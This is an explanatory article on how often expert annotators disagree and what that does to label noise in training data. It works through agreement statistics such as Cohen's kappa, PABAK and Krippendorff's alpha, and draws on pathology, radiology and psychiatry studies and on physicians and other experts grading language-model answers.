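# Disagreement among expert annotators and label noise in expert-judged training data

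## What is expert-judged training data, and how is agreement measured?

Expert-judged training data consists of cases, such as medical scans, tissue slides or chatbot answers, paired with specialists' judgements of them. A machine-learning model learns from these examples to judge new cases in the same way. Developers pay specialists because many tasks have no cheaper source of right answers. For example, only a trained reader can judge whether a faint shadow on a lung X-ray deserves attention. Trained readers often disagree, however. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, trace records of this disagreement in radiology back to the 1940s and note that readers can differ more from one another than the images do.

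A *rater* is a person who judges cases, also called an annotator, grader, labeller or reader. A *verdict* is one rater's judgement of one case, such as "malignant" or "answer A is better". The *label* is what the training set records for that case, which may be a single verdict or several combined.

### One chest X-ray, from reading to training set

*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built a public collection of chest X-rays. They gathered more than 100,000 scans from two large hospitals in Vietnam, removed everything that could identify a patient, and used a small neural network to filter out children's scans, poor images and pictures of other body parts. They then drew 18,000 of the remaining scans at random. Seventeen radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, read these scans through a web tool. For each scan, a radiologist worked through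 a list of 28 findings and diagnoses and drew a box around any finding that had a location, without seeing the patient's history or other radiologists' readings.

Three radiologists independently read each of the 15,000 training scans. The released file keeps all three verdicts, each with a code for the radiologist and a 1 or a 0 for each item on the list. Suppose two radiologists ticked pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one did not. The file then holds 1, 1 and 0 for that item, and whoever trains a model has to decide how to use them. They can record the majority verdict, 1, or use a *soft label*, which keeps the share of raters behind each verdict, here two thirds for pneumothorax. This scan is a *contested case* because qualified raters gave different verdicts on it.

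For the 3,000 test scans, three radiologists read each scan independently, and two senior colleagues then reviewed the readings, discussed the disagreements and decided the final label. Settling disagreements through discussion or a further expert, rather than by counting votes, is called *adjudication*. The test file contains only the final labels, so users cannot tell which ones were unanimous from the start. Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, appears in 0.41 percent of the training scans and 2.87 percent of the test scans. The different labeling procedures may have contributed to this gap, though the patients in the two sets may also have differed.

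Many other collections skip this stage. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two larger sets of chest X-rays, use labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such software introduces a high rate of errors of its own.

Calling a label wrong requires a *reference standard*, which is whatever people treat as the right answer for a case, such as a biopsy, an outcome or a panel's decision. *Label noise* is the departure of labels from that standard, where one exists. The noise is *random* when errors are independent from case to case and from rater to rater, as when a tired radiologist misses a rib fracture on one scan and another radiologist misses a different fracture on the next. If all the radiologists learned to read a certain harmless scar as disease, the noise is *systematic*, and a vote among them will not remove it because they share the error.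 Errors that depend on the features of the case also count as systematic, for example when everyone tends to miss a certain finding in heavy patients.

### What stands behind the verdict

Sometimes a later fact can check a verdict. A radiologist calls a nodule malignant, a surgeon removes a piece of it, and the laboratory finds cancer cells or does not. Or nobody operates, and the nodule has not grown five years later. A developer with access to such facts can count how many labels were wrong. (A biopsy result is itself a pathologist's verdict, so this standard is firmer than the X-ray reading without being infallible.)

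Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that no single error-free test exists for most conditions. Researchers therefore often convene a panel of experts, whose decision defines the right answer. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, for example, three physicians reviewed each patient's data without seeing one another's conclusions or the result of the test under study, and a diagnosis stood if at least two of them chose it. Mixed infections were counted as bacterial because doctors manage them in the same way. That convention is reasonable, though another panel could have chosen a different one. The panel could also be wrong about whether a patient had a bacterial infection, but the study contained no better evidence that could reveal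 the mistake.

Agreement with an expert panel can also make a method look better than it is. *Reply to Schouten et al* (2026), part of an exchange about criteria for a type of chronic pain, accepts that agreement between the experts and the criteria may be inflated where both rely on the same signs.

A *preference pair* consists of two answers and an expert's verdict on which one she prefers. For example, a physician might read two chatbot answers to a worried parent and pick the one she would rather have the parent read. No biopsy or outcome will show that she should have preferred the other, because there is no underlying fact to check her preference against. Verdicts often also depend partly on facts that can be checked. If one answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a reference book can settle that part of the comparison, but the balance between reassurance and caution remains a matter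 of judgement.

AI companies now buy such verdicts on a large scale. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford. She asks a model questions from her own practice, both as a patient would phrase them and in medical jargon, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, which has tens of thousands of experts in fields from medicine and law to wine. They grade answers against rubrics they write with colleagues, and can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and Micro1, and a PitchBook analyst estimated that the market is worth at least $17 billion. Mercor also hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to make a model funnier, which was difficult because people find different things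 funny.

Developers often train a *reward model* on verdicts about answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that it can score answers. They then use its scores to train the language model.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

When there is no outside fact to check labels against, researchers can mainly measure whether raters agree with one another. Statisticians call this reliability and distinguish it from validity, which needs an external criterion. Ratings can be highly reliable without being valid, since raters who share a mistaken rule will agree perfectly. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) likewise warns that agreement may reflect only the raters' shared beliefs.

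Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to compute but can mislead, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that agreement is harder to reach when there are more categories, so 80 percent agreement means more on a ten-way question than on a two-way one.

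Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own rate of positives and negatives but assigned them to cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number.

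For example, suppose two raters label the same 100 scans. Both call 40 scans positive and 50 negative, so they agree on 90 percent. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls five of those positive. Each rater has therefore called 45 scans positive and 55 negative, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.505. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80.

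Kappa falls when the finding is rare, even if the raters agree just as often. Suppose both raters call one scan positive and 89 negative, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling five of those positive. Agreement is still 90 percent, but each rater has now called only six scans positive, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11.

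The drop reflects how many disagreements chance alone would produce. Two people who each label six of 100 scans positive at random will disagree on about 11 of them. The actual raters disagreed on 10, which is barely better than chance. In the first example, chance would have produced about 50 disagreements, so 10 is a good result. The difference also shows up among scans that at least one rater called positive. The raters agreed on 40 of the 50 such scans when positives were common, but on only one of 11 when they were rare.

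A low kappa on a rare finding carries information about the labels, but it doesn't show that the raters are less skilled. Suppose two raters each catch 95 percent of diseased scans and correctly clear 95 percent of healthy ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the scans are diseased, but 0.14 if only one in a hundred is. This is a problem for medical training sets, where most findings are rare. In the training part of VinDr-CXR, a majority of readers saw a pneumothorax on 58 of 15,000 scans.

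### Adjusting for rare findings

Because of this, some authors report an adjusted figure. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is 2pₒ − 1, which fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the raters did. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but computes the chance term differently, so that a lopsided sample no longer drives it up. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 where one of two outcomes makes up more than 60 percent of cases. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters judged positive, divided by the total number of positive verdicts they gave. Negative agreement is calculated the same way from the negative verdicts. The two worked examples compare as follows.

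| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positives / joint negatives / splits | 40 / 50 / 10 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Negative agreement | 0.91 | 0.95 |

PABAK is identical in the two situations, and AC1 is slightly higher for the rare finding. Neither measure shows that the raters hardly ever agreed on a positive. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case. Li and colleagues asked six radiologists to label 100 chest X-rays as a step towards training an AI system, and chose adjusted measures because many findings were rare. For one finding, a blunting of the angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs, two experienced radiologists had a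 PABAK of 0.94 but a positive agreement of zero. They agreed on about 97 scans, all of which both had left unmarked for that finding. Li and colleagues reported positive agreement alongside the adjusted values, reasoning that an algorithm has to learn a finding from scans that show it.

In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two veterinary eye specialists judged from the left eye whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, but 52 of those were a joint "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers hypothetically split the 53 agreements into 27 joint "yes" and 26 joint "no" and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. They conclude that adjusted figures help in interpreting kappa but should not replace it. They also call the usual verbal scales (such as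 "slight" and "substantial") somewhat arbitrary. For training data, positive and negative agreement are probably the most useful figures to report alongside kappa, since they show which of the two labels one can trust.

### Grades, scores and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is wrong for an ordered scale, such as the four levels of glaucoma risk that experts at Google Health assigned to photographs of the retina (one photograph received all four levels). *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size. A gap of three levels is penalized three times as much as a gap of one under linear weights, and nine times as much under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the total observed penalty divided by the total penalty expected by chance.

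Cohen's kappa also takes only two raters, whereas seventeen people labelled VinDr-CXR. Fleiss' kappa handles more, provided that every case has the same number of verdicts. *Krippendorff's alpha* drops that condition too, and accepts categories, ordered grades and measurements alike. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between verdicts on the same case, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the pooled verdicts had fallen on the cases by chance. In his smallest example two observers judge ten items yes or no and match on six. Alpha is only 0.095.

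Alpha can change a good deal depending on how it treats the distance between ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, with many ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the steps as ordered and 0.48 when they treated them as unordered categories, because most disagreements were by one step.

A negative alpha means that raters disagreed more than chance would produce. Krippendorff gives two possible reasons, systematic disagreement and sampling error. For example, if one rater misreads the form and enters 1 for "normal" where the other enters 0, and half of 100 scans are normal, alpha is −0.99. Both raters see the same things in the scans, so the instructions need checking. A value just below zero is less worrying. If the single joint positive in the rare-finding example were a joint negative, alpha would fall from 0.12 to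 −0.05, while percent agreement would stay at 90.

Alpha and kappa also calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses how often each rater gives each verdict, and Hayes and Krippendorff object that this rewards raters for differing in those rates. The rare-finding example supports their objection. If all ten disagreements go the same way, so that one rater calls eleven scans positive and the other only one, kappa rises from 0.11 to 0.15, although the disagreement has become more systematic. Alpha stays at 0.12 because it is calculated from the pooled verdicts, regardless of who gave them.

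For numerical ratings, such as a quality score from 1 to 10, researchers mostly use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* writes it as

ICC = B / (B + W)

with B for the variance between cases and W for the variance among raters judging the same case. If both equal 4, the ICC is 0.5. For the average of three raters W shrinks to a third, and the value becomes 0.75. But it also becomes 0.75 for a single rater if the researcher picks a more varied set of cases, with B at 12, and the raters have not improved at all. An ICC from a sample that mixes very good and very bad answers therefore promises too much for a task where all the answers are decent.

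The ICC comes in several versions, and a reader has to know which one a study used. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* models each rating as the sum of an overall mean, a case effect, a rater effect and a residual error. Suppose the case, rater and error variances are 4, 1 and 1. The "consistency" version is appropriate if only the ranking of the cases matters. It leaves out the rater variance, because a strict rater lowers every score equally without changing the ranking, and gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the scores themselves have to be right, the "absolute agreement" version is appropriate. It includes the rater variance and gives 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

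### Two readings of a split vote

All of these coefficients measure how much raters disagree, but not why. Raters may split because someone made a mistake or because the question has no single answer. When two radiologists marked pneumothorax on the scan and the third did not, at least one of them was wrong, because there either was air around the lung or there was not. A better label would be closer to that fact. But suppose three physicians compare two replies to the worried parent. Two prefer the short reply because the parent will read it to the end, and the third prefers the one that lists the warning signs. None of them need have made a mistake, in which case a majority vote would record the more popular preference without showing that the third physician was wrong.

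## How often do medical specialists agree about the same case?

Medical specialists usually agree when a disease is clearly present or absent, but they agree much less often about borderline cases. For some diagnoses, two specialists reach the same conclusion less than half the time. Researchers measure this by having several specialists separately assess the same slides, scans or patients and comparing their conclusions.

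### Breast biopsies

Doctors often treat a biopsy as the reference standard for other tests, so it matters how reliably pathologists read one. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. They worked alone, had no time limit and used their usual diagnostic criteria.

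The researchers grouped the diagnoses into four categories. *Benign* slides show harmless tissue. *Atypia* means that cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), cancer cells fill a milk duct but have not broken out of it. In *invasive carcinoma*, cancer cells have spread into the surrounding tissue.

Three internationally known breast pathologists had already read all 240 slides independently and then met to resolve their differences. Their decisions served as the reference standard, and 75.3 percent of the participants' 6,900 diagnoses matched it. The agreement rate varied considerably by category.

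| Panel's diagnosis | Participants matched the panel | Participants' verdict too severe | Participants' verdict too mild | Panel members' own first verdicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

One of the atypia slides went to 27 pathologists. Nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. The patient might have been reassured, had extra check-ups or had surgery, depending on who read her slide. If a developer had hired three of these pathologists to label the slide, the majority label could have been "benign" or "atypia", depending on which three.

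The last column of the table is biased in the panel's favor, because its members' initial diagnoses contributed to the final ones. Even so, all three members initially agreed on only 180 of the 240 slides. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses are better predictors of patient outcomes. The 75.3 percent therefore measures agreement with a respected panel, and the true accuracy is unknown. However, the 75.3 percent figure does not depend much on the panel's more debatable decisions. On 17 slides, the panel initially disagreed and then settled on a diagnosis other than the participants' most common one. When the researchers used the participants' most common diagnosis for those slides instead, the results barely changed.

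Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than those who read fewer than five, who matched it 72 percent of the time. The pathologists' confidence in a diagnosis was a better predictor of agreement. When they felt confident, they matched the panel 79 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they did not. A developer could therefore get some idea of which labels to trust by asking raters to record their confidence in each verdict.

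### Other tissue and cell samples

Treatment of prostate cancer depends on how much of the tumour looks aggressive. Pathologists describe this with *Gleason patterns*. In pattern 3 the cancer still forms distinct glands, in pattern 4 the glands are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 they have largely disappeared. For *Inference of core needle biopsy whole slide images requiring definitive therapy* (2023), Tsuneki, Abe and colleagues asked ten pathologists to classify 100 slides as benign, indolent (patterns 4 and 5 make up less than 20 percent of the tumour) or aggressive. Doctors can monitor an indolent cancer, but an aggressive one needs treatment.

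Agreement among pathologists, on a chance-adjusted scale similar to kappa, was 0.93 for 25 clearly benign slides, 0.58 for 25 clearly indolent ones and 0.61 for 25 clearly aggressive ones. It was 0.18 for the remaining 25, which the researchers' own AI model had classified as both indolent and aggressive. On one of these, five pathologists chose "indolent" and five chose "aggressive". Using a model to pick borderline slides is unusual, but senior pathologists who later reviewed such slides confirmed that the patterns merged without a clear boundary.

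In some tasks, specialists have to find things as well as classify them. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025) had five pathologists mark every tumour cell on 19 images of a hereditary stomach cancer and assign each cell to one of three types: typical signet ring cells (named for their ring-like shape), atypical signet ring cells, and tumour cells of other shapes. The researchers compared each pair of pathologists using the *F1 score*, also called positive agreement. If one pathologist marks 100 cells, the other marks 80, and 60 of these are the same cells, F1 is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. The score leaves out joint negatives, which suits this task because nobody can say how many cells both pathologists rightly left unmarked.

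The mean F1 was 0.74 for marking any tumour cell. When the type also had to match, the average over the three types fell to 0.42, with 0.70 for typical signet ring cells, 0.34 for atypical ones and 0.23 for the rest. The pathologists mostly found the same cells but classified them differently. Lomans and colleagues point out that pathologists normally judge the lesion as a whole rather than classifying cells one by one. Agreement on the mix of cell types within a lesion was indeed higher, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

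Pathologists can also disagree about which cells to mark. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 446 microscope images on which four pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, drew boxes around noteworthy cells and chose among 34 categories. All four marked the same cell in only 11 percent of cases. In 35 percent, only one pathologist drew a box, so the other three had either overlooked the cell or thought it not worth marking.

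### Scans and photographs

Lung nodules are small round spots on a scan that may be cancer. Many researchers train software to find them using LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans. According to The Cancer Imaging Archive, it contains 1,018 cases, and four experienced chest radiologists read each one in two rounds. They worked separately in the first round. In the second, each saw the other three radiologists' anonymized marks, reconsidered their own and gave a final opinion, without having to reach agreement.

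Of the 2,669 spots that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, all four radiologists marked 928 that way, or 34.7 percent. This is low, given that each had seen the others' marks before deciding. Some of the disagreements may have been about size, since a radiologist who measured a nodule at 2.9 millimetres would have put it in a different category. The percentage also leaves out the large areas of lung where all four saw nothing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75.3 percent for breast biopsies.

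On chest X-rays, agreement depends heavily on the finding. In the labelling trial by Li and colleagues, kappa among the six radiologists ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, measured with a multi-rater version of PABAK. It was lowest for atelectasis, where a typical pair of radiologists agreed on about 70 of the 100 scans. One experienced radiologist marked atelectasis on 50 scans, while the other five each marked it on between 9 and 25. Li and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have disagreed because the instructions did not distinguish thin streaks of collapsed lung from larger collapsed areas.

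Only three individual labels had a positive agreement above 0.50: pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and "normal". A radiologist can recognize these from the image with almost no other information. An "infectious infiltrate" is harder, because the radiologist has to see a whitish patch in the lung and conclude that an infection caused it, which usually takes some knowledge of the patient. The two experienced radiologists used this label on 13 to 30 scans, with a positive agreement of 0.14. The two novices used it on two scans at most and preferred "decreased translucency", which means only that an area looks too white. They evidently noticed many abnormal areas but did not want to name a cause.

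Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite disagreement rates of about 30 to 40 percent for radiology in general. They also cite Raghu and colleagues, who tried to predict which cases specialists would disagree about when grading retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their predictions ranked the disputed one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At least some of the disagreement must therefore come from recognizable features of the cases.

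### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists rely mainly on what patients tell them and how they behave, with no slide or scan to look at. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the criteria for each diagnosis. Field trials before its fifth edition tested whether a second assessment of the same patient led to the same diagnosis. For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, kappa was only 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable".

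Agreement was higher for other diagnoses. In the essay collection *DSM-5*, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller lists kappas of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, reached 0.78, but mild neurocognitive disorder reached only 0.48. Clinicians have to distinguish the mild disorder from the ordinary forgetfulness of normal ageing. Borgohain and Mariathas report that values across all 23 diagnoses ranged from very good to unacceptable (below 0.20).

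Part of this variation may come from the patients. A slide doesn't change, but a patient may feel better by the second interview or mention something she left out of the first.

### The same specialist, weeks later

Specialists also disagree with themselves. Forty-nine pathologists from the breast biopsy study read their 60 slides again at least nine months later. They repeated their own diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive carcinoma, while two different pathologists agreed 89 percent of the time. The corresponding figures were 84 and 79 percent for DCIS, 84 and 77 percent for benign tissue, and 53 and 43 percent for atypia.

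Pathologists assessing atypia agreed with their own earlier verdicts only ten percentage points more often than with a colleague's. If they had differed mainly because each followed a fixed personal rule, they would have repeated their own verdicts nearly every time. Much of the disagreement over atypia therefore seems to reflect inconsistency within each pathologist as well as differences between them.

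The radiologists in the chest X-ray trial labelled the same scans again after at least three weeks. Their agreement with their own earlier labels ranged from perfect down to a PABAK of 0.26 for infiltrates of any kind, which means a radiologist gave the same label both times on 63 out of 100 scans.

The prostate study may be less of an exception than it looks. All ten pathologists largely repeated their verdicts after a month, with weighted kappas between 0.93 and 0.97, but Tsuneki and colleagues calculated these values over all 100 slides, 75 of which were clear-cut. Weighted kappa also penalizes a switch between neighbouring categories only lightly, so the pathologists may have changed many of their verdicts on the 25 borderline slides without lowering it much.

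A training set with only one verdict per case shows no disagreement, but the same rater might have labelled many of its borderline cases differently a few months later.

### Borderline grades and finer categories

In most of these studies, specialists agree most at the ends of a scale and least in the middle. *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* reports another example, in which pathologists scored 201 breast tumours as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ for HER2, a protein that some of these tumours carry in large amounts. The pathologists agreed completely on 49 percent of all the tumours, but on 73.5 percent of those with a consensus score of 3+.

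Pathologists misjudged atypia slides more often than benign ones partly because they can err in two directions on an atypia slide but only one on a benign slide. This cannot explain the whole difference, because 35 percent of the verdicts on atypia slides were too mild, and that alone is far more than the 13 percent of verdicts on benign slides that were too severe.

Agreement also tends to fall as categories get finer. The breast biopsy results illustrate this, since one can regroup the same 6,900 verdicts to answer simpler questions.

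| Question | Verdicts matching the panel | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four categories? | 75.3% | 0.66 |
| Benign, or anything worse? | 83.7% | 0.64 |
| DCIS or invasive carcinoma, or neither? | 89.7% | 0.79 |
| Invasive carcinoma, or not? | 98.4% | 0.91 |

Merging categories can never lower percent agreement, because verdicts that matched before still match. Kappa is more informative here, and it depends on where the remaining boundary lies. Asking only whether a slide is benign does not raise kappa above its value for all four categories, because many of the disputes were about that boundary. Asking only whether a slide shows invasive carcinoma removes nearly all the disputes.

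*Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports similarly disappointing agreement among nine breast pathologists who graded 425 slides of DCIS as low, intermediate or high. Some tended to give lower grades than others. Combining the low and intermediate grades reduced the variation only slightly, so most of the disagreement was probably about whether a slide was intermediate or high.

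A developer can get cleaner labels by merging categories if this removes a disputed boundary, but the model will then never learn the distinction. For breast biopsies that would be a serious loss, because women with atypia have a higher risk of later cancer and may need closer monitoring.

### Hard cases in study sets

The breast biopsy study upset many pathologists. In *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, Halasey describes their concern that it seemed to suggest nearly a quarter of diagnoses might be wrong. The main objection is that the study overrepresented atypia, which made up 30 percent of the test set but accounts for only 4 to 10 percent of breast biopsies in practice. Elmore and colleagues included so many of these cases on purpose, to get precise figures for the difficult categories, and they list this choice among the study's limitations.

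The objection is right about the overall figure. When the results are weighted by how common each diagnosis is among US women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy, the panel would confirm an estimated 92.3 percent of diagnoses. But this weighting makes some individual diagnoses look worse. The next table shows, for each diagnosis the pathologists gave, the share that the panel would confirm.

| Pathologist's verdict | Confirmed in the test set | Confirmed in ordinary practice (estimate) |
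|---|---|---|
| Benign | 68% | 97% |
| Atypia | 74% | 38% |
| DCIS | 81% | 70% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 88% | 98% |

The figure for atypia drops so far because atypia is rare. The pathologists called about 10 percent of the panel's benign slides atypia. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 benign biopsies and 100 with atypia. Taking the panel as correct, its pathologists would report atypia for about 97 of the benign biopsies and only 48 of the 100 with atypia. Similarly, in a training set built from routine pathology reports, such a panel would confirm nearly all of the "benign" labels but reject most of the "atypia" labels.

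The reweighting corrects only for the mix of cases. Participants had one slide per patient and could not order more stains or ask a colleague, as they might at work, so agreement in practice could be even higher.

Other studies leave out cases that experts disagreed on. Tsuneki and colleagues started with 1,321 prostate cancer slides and removed 310 because the senior pathologists who reviewed them did not agree well enough on whether the cancer was indolent or aggressive. They drew the 100 slides for their agreement study from the rest, so their agreement figures for clearly indolent and clearly aggressive cancers are probably higher than an ordinary hospital would see.

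*Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports how 46 Dutch pathologists in eight laboratories graded DCIS in routine work, without a test set. In one laboratory, one pathologist gave the intermediate grade to 15 percent of lesions and another to 77 percent. The pathologists saw different patients, and half of the 46 graded no more than about 15 lesions each. With 15 lesions, a pathologist whose long-run rate was 40 percent could easily give that grade to anywhere between 15 and 65 percent by chance. Differences between colleagues were statistically significant in two of the eight laboratories, including the one with the 15 and 77 percent rates.

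## How often do experts agree when they grade a language model's answers?

In published studies, experts who grade a language model's answers agree with each other about 50 to 84 percent of the time. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is usually between about 0.25 and 0.5 for unfiltered verdicts, compared with 0.66 between the pathologists and the expert panel in the breast biopsy study.

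Developers collect these verdicts in three formats. In a *preference* task, an expert chooses the better of two answers and sometimes says how much better it is. In a *scoring* task, the expert rates each answer on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. In a *rubric* task, the expert marks whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance".

In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues object that a preference verdict combines many qualities into a single ranking. The physicians who disagreed about the replies to the worried parent, for example, were weighing brevity against the mention of warning signs. With a rubric, they would at least judge the same quality.

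### Physicians marking criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. For part of it, 186 physicians judged models' answers against 34 criteria. Each case included a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, which the physician marked as met or not met. The released data contain 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, or about two per case. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, and 77.0 percent of all verdicts were "met".

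An agreement rate of 77.5 percent sounds respectable, but a physician who ticked "met" every time without reading anything would match a colleague on 77 percent of cases. If one treats every case as graded twice, the agreement expected by chance is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, and

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians disagreed most about failures. On the same assumption, both physicians would mark the criterion met in about 658 of 1,000 cases, both would mark it not met in 117, and they would split on 225. So when one physician says an answer fails a criterion, the other agrees only about half the time. A developer who wants to teach a model which answers are inadequate would have to rely on these "not met" verdicts.

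OpenAI reports lower agreement between physicians, at 55 to 75 percent. It probably used a different measure, macro F1, which is the average of positive and negative agreement and which OpenAI used to evaluate its automatic grader. In the example above, positive agreement is 0.85 and negative agreement is 0.51, so macro F1 is 0.68, within OpenAI's range.

Clinicians agree to a similar degree when they give numerical ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between clinicians was 0.43, so less than half of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers.

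### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, though one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. A comparison took over an hour on average, because the work could be a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

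The researchers gave each verdict a value H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated the agreement between two experts as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts score 0 if they choose opposite winners and 0.5 if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. The average score was 70.8 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered the usual coefficients less suitable for ordered verdicts, though weighted kappa can handle such verdicts. Chance agreement is at least 50 percent under this formula, so a weighted kappa with the same penalties would be at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42.

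Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts can more easily tell a weak model's work from a professional's. Experts would also be expected to agree more often by chance when most grades favor the same side.

Other experts later re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred GPT-5's work in 23 percent of their ratings. A developer who used only one expert per comparison would have recorded all of these comparisons as clear losses. The 70.8 percent agreement rate combines all 44 occupations, so it doesn't show whether lawyers agree with each other more than nurses do.

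Agreement was higher on academic questions. *ResearchQA* (2025) reports 84 percent agreement when people chose between two answers to questions from 75 scholarly fields.

Such percentages are hard to compare across studies because studies count ties differently. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same winner on 60 pairs and opposite winners on 10, and on the other 30 exactly one of them calls a tie. Their agreement is 60 percent if only identical verdicts count, 75 percent if a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, and 86 percent if the researcher drops the pairs with ties.

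### General preference data

Most public preference data come from general raters. In an early example, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), four people compared 500 pairs of answers. The fourth person matched the majority of the other three 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit for ties, close to the 60 percent reported in earlier work. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that people agreed with each other more than 80 percent of the time.

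*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgments in two larger collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which consist mainly of open-ended requests from real users. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair, marking a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. Weighted kappa was only 0.268. On 39 percent of the pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one rater's preference was clear.

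For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of choosing the better of two. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The raters were not specialists, and the researchers removed prompts containing code because the raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

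Zhang and colleagues inferred which of two answers each rater preferred by subtracting one's helpfulness score from the other's. Weighted kappa for these differences was 0.389, and raters' preferences diverged on 24 percent of about 12,000 pairs of answers.

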